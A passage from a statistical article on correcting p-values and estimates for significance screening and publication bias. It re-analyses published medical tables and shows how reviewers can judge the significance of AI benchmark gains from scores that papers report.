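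$$L(\mu) = \frac{\phi(z-\mu)}{1-\Phi(1.96-\mu)}$$

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. The corrected estimate is the μ with the highest likelihood. It is also the μ for which published gains would average exactly $z$.

For an observed gain of 2.5 standard errors, the estimate is about 1.0. If the true gain were that size, only about one attempt in six would clear the cut-off, and the observed gains in those attempts would average 2.5 standard errors. Miller's 2.5-point gap on MATH would shrink to about 1 point. Larry Hedges worked out estimates of this type in 1984 for collections of studies that leave out insignificant results, and Sebastian Zöllner and Jonathan Pritchard did so in 2007 for studies linking genes to disease.

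The table shows the correction for a range of observed gains. The last column assumes that the team would also have published a significant loss.

| Observed gain (standard errors) | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value | Estimate if only significant gains appear | Estimate if significant losses appear too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.028 | 0.56 | −1.7 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
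| 3.0 | 0.0027 | 0.054 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3.5 | 0.0005 | 0.009 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.001 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The estimate in the first row is negative because of the screen. Useless changes that clear 1.96 standard errors average 2.34, so a published gain of 2.2 is below their average. The estimate falls without limit as the observed gain approaches the cut-off (at 2.0 it is about −23). I would not read any of these numbers as evidence of harm. They mean that, after conditioning on the screen, the data contain almost no information about μ.

 

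Confidence intervals show the same thing. For an observed gain of 2.5 standard errors, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5. The interval that allows for the screen runs from −4.5 to 4.3 if only significant gains are published, and from −0.4 to 4.3 if significant losses are published too. The lower limits differ because a seriously harmful change would usually have produced a significant loss, which would be published only in the second case. Neufeld and colleagues warn that these intervals become extremely wide near the cut-off, and cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that the intervals' average width can be infinite.

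If the team would have published any positive difference, the corrected estimate for an observed gain of 2.5 is 2.48, which is almost the same.

### What many p-values show together

A reviewer cannot tell from a single p-value what screen it passed, but can learn more from a collection of them. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced p-curve in 2014 to test whether selective reporting alone could explain a set of significant results. The analyst discards every p-value above 0.05, divides the rest by 0.05, and combines them into one test. The divided p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 if none of the effects is real, and small values are more common if some are.

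If five gains each have a p-value of 0.01, each has a selective p-value of 0.2, which is unconvincing alone. The current version of p-curve converts each selective p-value to a z-score, adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of five. The result corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.03.

Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, recommend against using p-curve. In one of their examples, three studies have z-scores of 4, 3.4 and 1.964, and p-curve gives a combined p-value of 0.048. Rounding the last z-score to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to 0.198. This happens because p-curve divides each p-value by 0.05, so a p-value just under 0.05 becomes almost exactly 1. Converting that to a z-score gives an enormous number, which can cancel any amount of evidence from the other studies. They also show that strengthening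 one study's result can weaken the overall verdict.

They also object that researchers often treat a significant p-curve as evidence that every effect in the set is real. The test rejects the hypothesis that all the effects are zero, so it supports only the conclusion that at least one is real. Morey and Davis-Stober reviewed the p-curves in 186 papers and found that 84% were significant.

Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, accepts that these problems can occur but argues that they are rare. He simulated sets of about 10 significant studies and lowered every p-value by 0.001, which weakened the combined result in at most 2.8% of the simulations. Adding an eleventh study with a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the power of p-curve by at most 5 percentage points. He puts the chance of a p-value that close to 0.05 at about 1 in 2,500 for a study with 35% power. The p-curve app also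 shows how the result changes without the most extreme p-values.

These simulations address the complaint about sensitivity fairly well, though rounding makes the problem more common than he suggests. If papers print z-scores to two decimals, the same study has about a 1 in 540 chance of appearing as a significant "1.96". The simulations do not address the objection about meaning, because a p-curve of 10 p-values cannot show a reviewer whether one particular gain is real.

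Attempts to estimate more than this from significant results have had problems. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) reports that p-curve predicted a 91% success rate for a large psychology replication project in which 36% of replications succeeded. The blog belongs to Ulrich Schimmack, co-author of z-curve, a rival method designed to infer the full set of studies, including unpublished ones, from the significant z-scores.

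Erik van Zwet criticized z-curve in *Concerns about the z-curve method* (2026), using simulated sets of 100 studies in which a quarter of the effects were zero and the rest were large. In 40 of 100 runs, z-curve estimated that there were no zero effects. Its 95% interval for the share of all studies that reach significance contained the true value only 65% of the time. This happens because only about one of the 25 zero effects reaches significance, alongside about 73 real effects. Schimmack replied that real literatures don't look like the simulated one. His co-author František Bartoš broadly accepted the simulation and said that the interval does much better with 1,000 studies.

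Andrews and Kasy took a different route in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019). They estimate how much more likely significant results are to appear in print, either by comparing original studies with systematic replications or by comparing studies of differing precision on the same question. This replaces the all-or-nothing screen with a ratio. If a non-significant result is $r$ times as likely to appear as a significant one, Sood's formula gives, for any p-value below 0.05,

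$$p_{\text{sel}} = \frac{p_{\text{ord}}}{0.05 + 0.95\,r}$$

The psychology figures that Lee cites (44% positive results in registered reports, 96% in standard papers) give a rough estimate of $r$. If both groups tested equally promising hypotheses, and selective publication explains the whole difference, $r$ is about 0.03, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.37 instead of 0.6. The correction shrinks quickly as publication becomes less selective. The same p-value becomes 0.21 if $r$ is 0.1, and 0.057 if $r$ is 0.5.

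### Whether to condition at all

Some statisticians think conditioning on the screen is the wrong approach. Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, treat the screening, the correction and the final test as one procedure, and ask how many discoveries it makes for a given error rate. They show that for every conditional procedure there is an unconditional one that rejects at least as many hypotheses. A procedure that keeps its error rate below 5% within every possible selection also keeps it below 5% on average, so it is already a valid unconditional procedure, and dropping the conditional requirement may allow more rejections.

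A team that tests one useless change, screens it at 0.05 and then requires a selective p-value below 0.05 will claim success only 0.25% of the time. If a 5% false positive rate was acceptable, the team has given up a great deal of power unnecessarily. It would do better to run the ordinary test once and report the result whatever it is.

Goeman and Solari also simulated 100 hypotheses, of which up to 10 were false, and tested only the one with the smallest p-value. The conditional test rejects if that p-value is at most 0.05 times the second smallest, and the unconditional test rejects if it is below about 0.0005. The unconditional test rejected more often in every scenario they tried. The conditional test lost power as they added real effects, because a second real effect makes the second smallest p-value small too, which lowers the threshold.

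They also object that conditioning discards real evidence. In the example with 850 papers, real improvements passed the screen 80% of the time and useless changes 5% of the time, so passing makes the odds that a change works 16 times higher. A selective p-value excludes that evidence and measures only what the result adds beyond having passed.

McGough and colleagues address a related argument for closed testing. In their example of 100 researchers, the family-wise error rate is 5% and the selective error rate is 80%. They attribute the gap to the treatment of the 95 researchers whose overall test failed. The family-wise rate, the share of researchers who make any false claim, includes these 95 as correct decisions. The selective rate excludes them because they never tested the coefficient.

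Neufeld and colleagues use a simulation to argue for conditioning. One candidate has a true effect of 4 standard errors, the others have none, and the analyst reports an interval for whichever scores highest. A Bonferroni correction, which widens the interval to allow for the number of candidates, should make it cover the true effect at least 90% of the time. It does so in 98% of all simulated data sets, but in only 81% of those where the wrong candidate wins. An analyst who picks the wrong candidate is therefore also too likely to be wrong about its effect, which they call being "wrong twice". They concede that conditioning can remove almost all power, and that unconditional coverage may be the more realistic goal when it does.

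Much of this disagreement depends on who is doing the analysis. Goeman and Solari write from the position of an analyst who controls the whole procedure and can choose not to screen. They accept selection-adjusted p-values without further correction only if the analyst did not control the selection and uncorrected tests would have been suitable if someone had fixed the same hypotheses in advance.

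A reader of published AI gains meets the first condition. The reader did not choose the screen, cannot undo it, and never sees the comparisons that failed. An error rate that stays low because 95 unpublished researchers made no claim is of little use to someone reading the other five papers, so the selective error rate is the better target. Whether the reader meets the second condition depends on how many gains they check. Someone who checks one gain can use its selective p-value as it stands. Someone who checks 50 needs a further correction for the number of papers, because two or three would be expected to pass even if none of the gains were real.

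A developer's own evaluation team, by contrast, has the record of every comparison, including the failures, so it has no reason to throw away the information in the screen. It should use ordinary p-values, corrected for the number of comparisons it ran.

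## Simulations and re-analyses of published medical tables

McGough and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and then applied it to two medical studies, one of bone density and one of sleep in older adults. The simulation results support the theory. The sleep re-analysis appears to contain a mistake that changes its conclusion.

### Error rates after the screen

In the main simulation, each data set has 100 observations and 10 predictors, and the outcome is pure noise, so every true coefficient is zero. The simulation tests the first coefficient only in data sets where the overall F-test rejects at 0.05, and it covers 100,000 such data sets. The ordinary p-values cluster near zero, while the selective p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as Theorem 2.1 predicts.

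The authors plot these results as curves and don't print an error rate, but the rate is easy to calculate for a large sample, where the error variance is effectively known. After this screen, an ordinary test at 0.05 falsely rejects about 19% of the time with 10 predictors, compared with 37% with three and the 50% found earlier with two. The rate falls because the tested predictor contributes less to the overall F when it is one of many.

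A second simulation, with three useless predictors, applies the standard corrections for multiple testing. Bonferroni's correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Scheffé's is stricter because it covers every possible comparison among the coefficients at once. Neither brings the selective error rate down to 5%. The table gives large-sample rates for this case. These rates don't come from the paper, but its curves for 100 observations show the same failures of both corrections.

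| Test of one useless coefficient at 0.05 | False rejections after the screen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | 37% |
| Bonferroni for two tests (the overall test and this one) | 28% |
| Closed testing | 27% |
| Bonferroni for three tests (one per coefficient) | 23% |
| Scheffé | 10% |
| Selective p-value | 5% |

A useless predictor passes Scheffé's test only about 0.5% of the time. But any result that passes it has also passed the overall F-test, which only 5% of these data sets do. Among the reported results, the rate is therefore 0.5 out of 5, or about 10%.

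In the same simulation, the selective p-values are much too large when all the data sets are included, even those that failed the overall test. A reader who corrects for screening therefore discards evidence if the researchers would have published the result anyway.

The authors also compare their method with the older chi-squared method of Heller, Meir and Chatterjee. They use only 30 observations and 10 useless predictors, which leaves 19 residual degrees of freedom. With the usual estimate of the variance, the chi-squared test and the F-test both reject in 5.2% of 10,000 data sets, and the chi-squared test alone rejects in another 7.2%. The chi-squared method therefore corrects for a screen that more than twice as many data sets pass as pass the F-test.

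Among 5,000 data sets that pass the F-test, the older method's p-values are too small with the usual variance estimate and too large with a cautious estimate or even the true variance. The new method's p-values are uniform. The two screens become equivalent as the sample grows, so this is a hard case for the older method, and the comparison matters most for small studies.

### When the data do not fit the model

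All these simulations draw data from the model that the theorem assumes. They could have exposed an error in the proof or the code, but they don't test whether real data behave like the model or whether researchers screened the results in a particular table with an F-test at 0.05.

Further simulations relax the first of these assumptions. They generate 30 observations with errors from four non-normal distributions, including one that takes only the values 1 and −1, and continue until 5,000 data sets pass the screen. When the two predictors are continuous, the selective p-values look uniform for all four distributions. When the predictors instead indicate which of three groups of 10 each observation belongs to, the p-values still look uniform for three of the distributions but are too small for the two-valued one.

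Two-valued outcomes, which McGough and colleagues call "somewhat pathological", are common in AI evaluation, where benchmarks usually mark each answer right or wrong. The failure they report comes from groups of 10. Averages over hundreds of questions are much closer to normally distributed, so the problem should shrink as the benchmark grows. But they did not simulate larger groups with two-valued outcomes, so a reviewer cannot tell from their paper how many questions are enough.

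The simulation with unequal variances has three groups of 20 with error variances of 1, 4 and 2.25. The selective p-values were somewhat too small, although the overall F-test still rejected at about the right rate.

### Power and interval width

Researchers who still have their data could avoid the problem by randomly splitting the data in half. They run the overall F-test on one half and, if it rejects the null hypothesis, test the coefficient on the other half. The second test needs no correction because the two halves are independent.

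To compare the approaches, the authors again simulate 100 observations and 10 predictors, but now vary the first predictor's effect from 0 to 0.8 times the standard deviation of the errors. They screen at levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. At all three levels, an overall test on all the data detects the effect more often than one on half the data.

In the second step, among the data sets that pass the screen, the selective test in the May 2026 version of the paper clearly beats sample splitting only when the screen is at 0.5. A strict screen uses up much of the evidence about the one predictor that matters, which leaves less for the selective test. Splitting always reserves half the data for the second step, so its power there is nearly the same whatever the screen. The 2025 version, which used an older method, reported a more general advantage for the selective test.

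I don't think this counts heavily against the method here, because a reader with only a published table cannot split the data and would otherwise have to use the uncorrected p-value. The selective test also does better when other predictors have real effects. In a repeat of the simulation with the other nine coefficients at 0.1, the data sets pass the screen largely because of those nine, which leaves more evidence about the first coefficient.

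The simulation of confidence intervals uses five useless predictors and 1,000 data sets that pass a screen at 0.05. The selective intervals contain the true value as often as they should, but the ordinary ones contain it much less often. In a large sample, an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true value only about 73% of the time.

The selective intervals are widest when the true effect is moderate, since a sample then often passes by a small margin and only because of the tested predictor. They are narrow when the true effect is large, because nearly every sample passes and little correction is needed. They are also narrower when the true effect is close to zero, because a sample that passes has usually done so through a chance association with one of the other predictors.

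The last simulation tests corrected estimates, using a model with two predictors and 50 observations. The true coefficients are 0.5 for the first predictor and zero for the second. In 10,000 data sets that pass the screen, the ordinary estimates of the first coefficient centre on about 0.8. The corrected estimates centre much closer to 0.5 but are more spread out.

### Bone density: a correction that hardly matters

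The first re-analysis uses data from a US government health survey. Xu and Wu reported in 2018 that hip bone density had fallen among American adults between 2005 and 2014. McGough and colleagues take the 7,135 men over 30, adjust for age, and compare each pair of four survey periods. Density was lower in 2013–14 than in each earlier period, by 0.016 to 0.020 grams per square centimetre, and the three earlier periods did not differ significantly. The selective estimates, intervals and p-values match the ordinary ones to three decimals.

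The closed form shows why most of the comparisons need no correction. A tutorial for lmFScreen repeats the analysis and prints an overall F of 6.81 for differences among the periods. With three predictors and 7,130 residual degrees of freedom, the screen at 0.05 requires 2.61. The difference between 2005–06 and 2007–08 has a t of −0.80, so by the rule given earlier its p-value needs no correction if the overall F is at least

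$$2.61\left(1+\frac{0.80^2}{7130}\right)+\frac{0.80^2}{3} \approx 2.82$$

The low figure for 2013–14 gets the regression through the screen without any help from this pair.

By contrast, the comparison of 2005–06 with 2013–14 has a t of −4.05, so the overall F would have to reach 8.07, which it does not. If there were no true difference, the comparison would have passed the screen with a probability of 0.052. Dividing the ordinary p-value of 0.00005 by this probability gives 0.0010, which matches the tutorial's output. The correction multiplies the p-value by about 19, but the original was so small that the difference remains clearly significant.

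The paper's table prints this p-value as 0.000, not 0.001, probably because its model has four coefficients, one per period, and no intercept. The null hypothesis of its overall test is then that all four age-adjusted averages are zero, not that they are equal. Bone density is never zero, so F is above 5,000 and no comparison needs correcting. The tutorial removes the intercept first and tests three coefficients, which is the right test for a change over time.

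(The tutorial's smallest p-values are also imprecise. The package's fitting function uses 10,000 random draws by default, so a p-value of 0.0003 rests on about three of them.)

### Sleep study: recomputing a published table

McGough and colleagues had no raw data for their second re-analysis, which used a table from *Longitudinal Sleep Patterns and Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (Keil, Schindler and colleagues, 2023). The study included 826 people from a long-running project in Seattle. The table compares three age groups on a depression questionnaire, hours of sleep and two tests of cognitive function. For each measure, it gives the group means and standard deviations, an ANOVA p-value, and p-values for pairs of groups.

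McGough and colleagues assume that Keil's team would have skipped the pairwise tests after a non-significant ANOVA. They then recalculate all 12 comparisons. Ten of them have ordinary p-values below 0.05, and eight remain below it after the correction. The two that do not are both for depression:

- between people under 65 and those aged 65 to 84, the p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.118
- between people aged 65 to 84 and those of 85 or over, it rises from 0.016 to 0.100.

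These two figures are wrong if the screen was the usual ANOVA test. The recalculation below is not in the paper, but anyone can check it from the printed scores.

| Age group | Number | Mean depression score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 150 | 9.33 | 7.16 |
| 65–84 | 449 | 7.60 | 5.84 |
| 85 and over | 227 | 8.79 | 5.68 |

The overall mean, weighted by group size, is 8.241. The variation between and within groups is

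$$SSB = 150(1.089)^2 + 449(0.641)^2 + 227(0.549)^2 \approx 430.8$$

$$SSW = 149(7.16)^2 + 448(5.84)^2 + 226(5.68)^2 \approx 30{,}209$$

so R² is 430.8/30,640, or 0.01406. Three groups leave 823 residual degrees of freedom, and the residual variance is 30,209/823, or 36.71. The overall F is (430.8/2)/36.71, or 5.87. Keil and colleagues report 5.851 with 2 and 823 degrees of freedom, and rounding in the printed means accounts for the gap.

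The t statistics for the two comparisons are

$$t = \frac{9.33-7.60}{\sqrt{36.71\left(\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{449}\right)}} \approx 3.03, \qquad t = \frac{8.79-7.60}{\sqrt{36.71\left(\frac{1}{449}+\frac{1}{227}\right)}} \approx 2.41$$

The remaining steps apply the closed form with a screen at 0.05, first with two predictors and then with three.

| Quantity | Under 65 and 65–84 | 65–84 and 85 or over |
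|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-value | 0.0025 | 0.0161 |
| **Two predictors** ($\nu$ = 823, $F^*$ = 3.007, $c$ = 0.00731) | | |
| $D$ | 0.00308 | 0.00709 |
| $q$ | 0.00421 | 0.00016 |
| $\sqrt{\nu q}$ | 1.86 | 0.37 |
| Chance of passing for a useless difference | 0.063 | 0.714 |
| Selective p-value | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| **Three predictors** ($\nu$ = 822, $F^*$ = 2.616, $c$ = 0.00955) | | |
| $D$ | 0.00306 | 0.00708 |
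| $q$ | 0.00645 | 0.00240 |
| $\sqrt{\nu q}$ | 2.30 | 1.40 |
| Chance of passing for a useless difference | 0.0215 | 0.161 |
| Selective p-value | 0.118 | 0.100 |

With two predictors, both differences remain significant at 0.05. Rounding in the printed means could move the p-value of 0.040 by about 0.004, which would still leave it below 0.05. With three predictors, the calculation reproduces the published figures to three decimals.

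A reader can therefore re-test this table without the data, but miscounting one integer can reverse the conclusion. Entering 3 gives an overall F of 3.91, which still exceeds its threshold, so the software would return a plausible answer with no sign of the mistake.

### Which count is right

Two is the right count for three groups, as in the earlier example with three prompts. Keil's team reports 2 degrees of freedom for its ANOVA, and McGough and colleagues give $K-1$ for $K$ groups in their own ANOVA section. The documentation for `psel_retro` defines $p$ as the number of predictors excluding the intercept, and their bone-density tutorial correctly enters three coefficients for four periods.

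But in the re-analysis they write the sleep model with three coefficients, one per age group, and a null hypothesis that all three are zero. As in the bone-density model, this would mean that every group has an average score of zero. The F for that hypothesis is about 513, and neither p-value would then need correction. The published figures fit only a mixture of the two readings, with the sums of squares taken from the comparison of means and the number of predictors from the model with one coefficient per group.

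The revision did not fix this. The 2025 version gives 0.117 and 0.099, and the 2026 version, which uses a new method, gives 0.118 and 0.100. The script for the sleep analysis, which belongs with the paper's replication code and not with the package, would show where the 3 came from. Until the authors comment, a miscount is an inference, but the match to three decimals on both comparisons strongly supports it.

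The error does not affect the theorem or the method, but it removes the paper's only example of a real published finding that loses its significance.

Keil's team applied the Šidák correction to its pairwise tests to allow for the three comparisons of each measure, which raises the p-values from 0.0025 and 0.016 to 0.008 and 0.048. (The table lists 0.008 and 0.05, but apparently for the wrong pairs.) To allow for both the screen and the three comparisons, a reader can multiply each selective p-value by three. This is valid, though perhaps too cautious, because each selective p-value is uniform among screened results when its own null hypothesis is true. The resulting values are 0.12 and 0.07, so neither difference is significant after this correction. The published conclusion may therefore be defensible, but not for the reason given in the paper.

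### A comparison that does not survive

Another line of Keil's table, which McGough and colleagues did not re-analyse, shows the full effect of the Šidák correction. It concerns how much each person's reported hours of sleep varied between visits, for the 614 people with at least three visits. The overall F is 3.378, just above the 3.010 needed for significance at 0.05. After the correction, the p-value for the difference between the two younger groups is 0.04.

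Undoing the Šidák correction gives an ordinary p-value of about 0.0135 and a t of 2.48. This difference accounts for about 90% of the overall F. If there were no true difference, the comparison would have passed the screen only 2% of the time, so the selective p-value is about 0.66, even with the correct count of two predictors. If the ANOVA was used as a screen, the comparison provides no evidence that variability differs between those age groups.

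This does not affect the study's main finding, that people whose sleep varied more were more likely to become cognitively impaired. That finding comes from a survival model of the time until impairment, not from the ANOVA.

### Whether there was a screen at all

All these corrections assume that Keil's team would have run the pairwise tests only after a significant ANOVA. In the methods section, the team reports using ANOVA "with Šídák multiple comparison test used for post hoc analysis", but never says that the pairwise tests depended on the ANOVA. The results can't settle the question, because every ANOVA in the table is significant. McGough and colleagues acknowledge this and make the assumption for the sake of demonstration, on the grounds that "post hoc" usually refers to tests that follow a significant overall result.

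If the team would have run and reported the pairwise tests anyway, the ordinary p-values of 0.003 and 0.016 for depression need no correction for screening. For sleep variability, the ordinary p-value of 0.0135 would apply instead of 0.66.

McGough and colleagues cite three papers that do state the rule, including a study of spinal surgery in adolescents with a figure caption explaining that pairwise comparisons were made only after a significant omnibus test. Readers of papers like these can apply the correction without guessing whether there was a screen.

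## What AI papers report and what can be rebuilt from it

A reader can rerun the statistical tests on Keil's sleep table because it gives the size, mean and standard deviation of every group. A typical results table in an AI paper gives only one percentage per model, with no measure of uncertainty.

### How often researchers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 71 (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This count includes papers with error bars but no test, so the share with a test is probably lower. The figure is also rough. When second reviewers re-coded 46 of the papers, agreement across all the questions was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

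These papers mainly present benchmarks rather than claim gains. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examines 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 that do compare systems, and records whether each one tested any difference in scores for statistical significance. The share that did peaked at 65.0% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016.

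One reason may be that researchers began copying their competitors' scores from earlier papers instead of re-running the systems. Few did this before 2015, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. The usual tests in machine translation need both systems' output, so they can't be run with only a copied score.

*Typed Decision Models* (2026), a more recent audit of one narrow research area, found better reporting. Of the 27 papers that evaluate a model, 15 give confidence intervals or significance tests for their headline results. But in at least seven of the 27, the authors changed the design, metric or threshold after seeing results. In one, a series of changes to the input raised the correlation with the correct scores from 0.576 to 0.797. Making such changes after seeing results is also a form of selection, and no formula based on a 0.05 screen describes it.

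For models that companies release, the available counts cover other gaps in reporting. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 published results from 30 organizations in *EVALUATION CARDS*. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to re-run the evaluation, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. When a developer and an outside group both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of them.

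Reuel and colleagues also flag cases where two parties' scores differ by more than 5%. They use the same threshold for every benchmark and ignore sampling error, so a flagged difference on a small benchmark may be due to chance.

### What the correction needs and what papers print

The closed-form formula for a selective p-value takes five inputs. The table compares these inputs with what a reader gets from a paper that reports two models' scores on one benchmark.

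| Input | What the paper offers |
|---|---|
| Number of observations, $n$ | The number of questions, if the authors used the whole benchmark |
| Number of predictors, $p$ | Always 1, since the only predictor is which model answered |
| R² or overall F | Not needed, because with one predictor F is t squared |
| t | The gap between the scores, usually without its standard error |
| Screening level, α0 | Usually nothing |

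Papers that run regressions across many models, such as *The Token Tax*, report most of these figures, as do many trials that compare groups of people with and without AI tools. Papers that report an ordinary benchmark gain omit two of the inputs, t and α0.

A reader could learn α0 from a plan that the researchers published in advance. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to such a plan, and it is empty for every benchmark. (This may partly reflect what their sources collect.)

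For company releases, a screen at 0.05 may be the wrong model of how results are selected. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 38.5% appeared in only one release. Baack and colleagues think the developers probably ran more evaluations than they announced and chose the ones that suited the story they wanted to tell. A reader can't express this kind of selection as a significance level.

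*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological risk evaluations, comes closer to what a reviewer needs. It calls for developers to report a labelled measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and whether the score is the highest they obtained under any test condition. An honest answer on the last item would describe the selection event, but correcting for it would require a different formula.

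### What two accuracies allow

Suppose a new model scores 78% on a benchmark of 500 questions and the old one scores 75%. If the paper prints nothing else, a reviewer can still run the unpaired test, which treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22 + 0.75\times0.25}{500}} = 0.0268, \qquad z = \frac{0.03}{0.0268} = 1.12$$

The p-value is 0.26, but it doesn't account for both models answering the same 500 questions, as a paired comparison would. Questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't affect the gap, so a paired comparison depends only on $b$, the number that only the new model got right, and $c$, the number that only the old model got right. The difference $b - c = 15$ can be calculated from the scores, but $b$ and $c$ themselves can't.

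In an extreme example from *w2d error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, one model's error is 0.1 lower than another's on each of 1,000 test cases. The first model is clearly better, even if each model's average has a standard error of 0.5.

For the 500-question benchmark, the possibilities run from 15 disagreements, all in favour of the new model, to 235. The upper limit arises because the old model got 125 questions wrong, so $b$ can't be larger than that. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error of the paired difference is

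$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

| Only new model right | Only old model right | Correlation between the models' answers | Paired standard error (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.00008 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.011 |
| 37 | 22 | 0.67 | 1.53 | 0.050 |
| 53 | 38 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 0.12 |
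| 98 | 83 | −0.01 | 2.69 | 0.26 |
| 125 | 110 | −0.31 | 3.06 | 0.33 |

(These p-values use the normal approximation. The exact sign test gives 0.00006 for the first row and 0.36 for the last.)

The same two scores are therefore consistent with both overwhelming evidence of a gain and no evidence of one. The last row is unlikely, because models tend to miss the same questions. If their answers are not negatively correlated, the paired p-value is no higher than the unpaired one, which is 0.26.

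The correction for selection has the same problem. Suppose the team ran the paired test and would have published only a p-value below 0.05. A reviewer who divides the unpaired 0.26 by 0.05 gets 5.3, which is not a probability and wrongly suggests that the result missed the cutoff. The reviewer can infer from its publication that the models disagreed on at most 59 questions, but the selective p-value could still be anywhere from about 0.002 to 1.

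In two cases, a reviewer can tell from the scores alone whether a gap is significant. A gap of five questions or fewer can never be significant at 0.05 in a sign test, because even five disagreements that all go one way have a p-value of 0.0625. This rules out any gap up to 1 point on 500 questions and up to 3 points on HumanEval, which has 164. A gap with an unpaired p-value of at most 0.0025 is still significant at 0.05 after the p-value is divided by 0.05, and a paired test would normally give an even smaller p-value. With 500 questions and an old score of 75%, the new model would need to score about 83% to reach that threshold.

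None of this works for a score that is not an average over questions. BLEU, the standard score in machine translation, measures how closely a system's whole output matches human translations. Marie and colleagues took one system's output, which had a BLEU score of 25.5, and replaced a single sentence with one token repeated 10,000 times. The score fell to 18.7, but the difference was not significant. Their test recalculates both scores on random resamples of the sentences, and the altered sentence is missing from more than a third of them. Another system scored only 1.1 points higher than the original, and that difference was significant. A reviewer can therefore infer little about the p-value from a BLEU gap and the number of sentences, even when the gap is large.

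### The one number that would close the gap

Miller gives the variance of the paired difference in terms of the unpaired variance:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n}$$

Here $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' expected scores on a question, so their covariance is large when the models find the same questions easy. A reader who has each model's standard error and the correlation $r$ between their scores can use an equivalent form:

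$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

The most useful number to report is therefore the standard error of the difference. The correlation would work equally well, as would the number of questions that only one of the two models got right, if each answer is scored as right or wrong. Miller recommends that authors report the difference, its standard error and the correlation for every pair of models they compare.

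Miller's fictional 2.5-point gap on MATH shows how much the correlation can matter. With the unpaired standard error of 1.0 points, the selective p-value was about 0.24. Miller gives the correlation as 0.50, which lowers the standard error of the difference to 0.7 points. The ordinary p-value is then about 0.0004 and the selective p-value about 0.007, so a gain that looked like a product of the screen becomes convincing.

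Without that figure, a reviewer needs the item-level data, which is why the *evalci* library takes "a table of items, not a pair of scalars" as input. A reviewer could also borrow a typical value from other models, since Wang found that paired standard errors are quite predictable across pairs. That gives a plausible p-value for the gain, but not the one the paper's item-level data would give.

### What "±" means

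Some papers report a score with an uncertainty, such as "78.0 ± 1.0", without defining the uncertainty. The 1.0 could be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval.

If a paper prints a ± figure without saying what it is, a reader can usually identify it when the score comes from a single run on right-or-wrong questions. The reader can calculate the possible values from the score and the number of questions, and only one will match the printed figure. For a score of 78% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.9 points, half the width of the 95% confidence interval is 3.6 points, and the standard deviation of individual questions is 41 points.

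P-values are harder to recompute when a paper reports results over repeated runs. Suppose a paper reports 78.0 ± 1.0 for the new model and 75.0 ± 1.0 for the old one, each over five runs. A t-test on the two sets of runs has 8 degrees of freedom, and its p-value depends on what the reader takes ± to mean.

| Meaning of "± 1.0" | t | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value, screen at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
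| Standard deviation of the runs | 4.74 | 0.0015 | 0.029 |
| Standard error of the mean | 2.12 | 0.067 | None, since it fails the screen |
| 95% interval, as 1.96 standard errors | 4.16 | 0.0032 | 0.063 |
| 95% interval, from the t distribution | 5.89 | 0.0004 | 0.007 |

Which reading is right matters more after the correction. Three of the four give a clearly significant ordinary p-value, but only two give a clearly significant corrected one, and the two ways of calculating a 95% interval give corrected p-values on opposite sides of 0.05.

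*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reprints a checklist in which conference organizers tell authors to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, how they calculated it, and which source of variation it captures.

To recompute a valid p-value, a reviewer needs the right source of variation as well as the right formula. Bean and colleagues credit the paper on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for reporting standard deviations over multiple runs. But repeated runs on a fixed set of questions show only how much a model's results vary on those questions. A p-value based on these standard deviations applies to what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. Testing a claim about general mathematical ability also requires the variation between questions.

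A labelled interval can also be wrong. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong answers even where answers could earn partial credit, which makes the intervals too wide. He thinks the intervals are probably too narrow on reading-comprehension benchmarks, where several questions share one passage.

The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* argues that error bars showing standard errors make readers overconfident. A reviewer can recompute a p-value from either a standard error or a confidence interval, as long as the paper specifies which one it reports.

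### Checking whether the printed scores are possible

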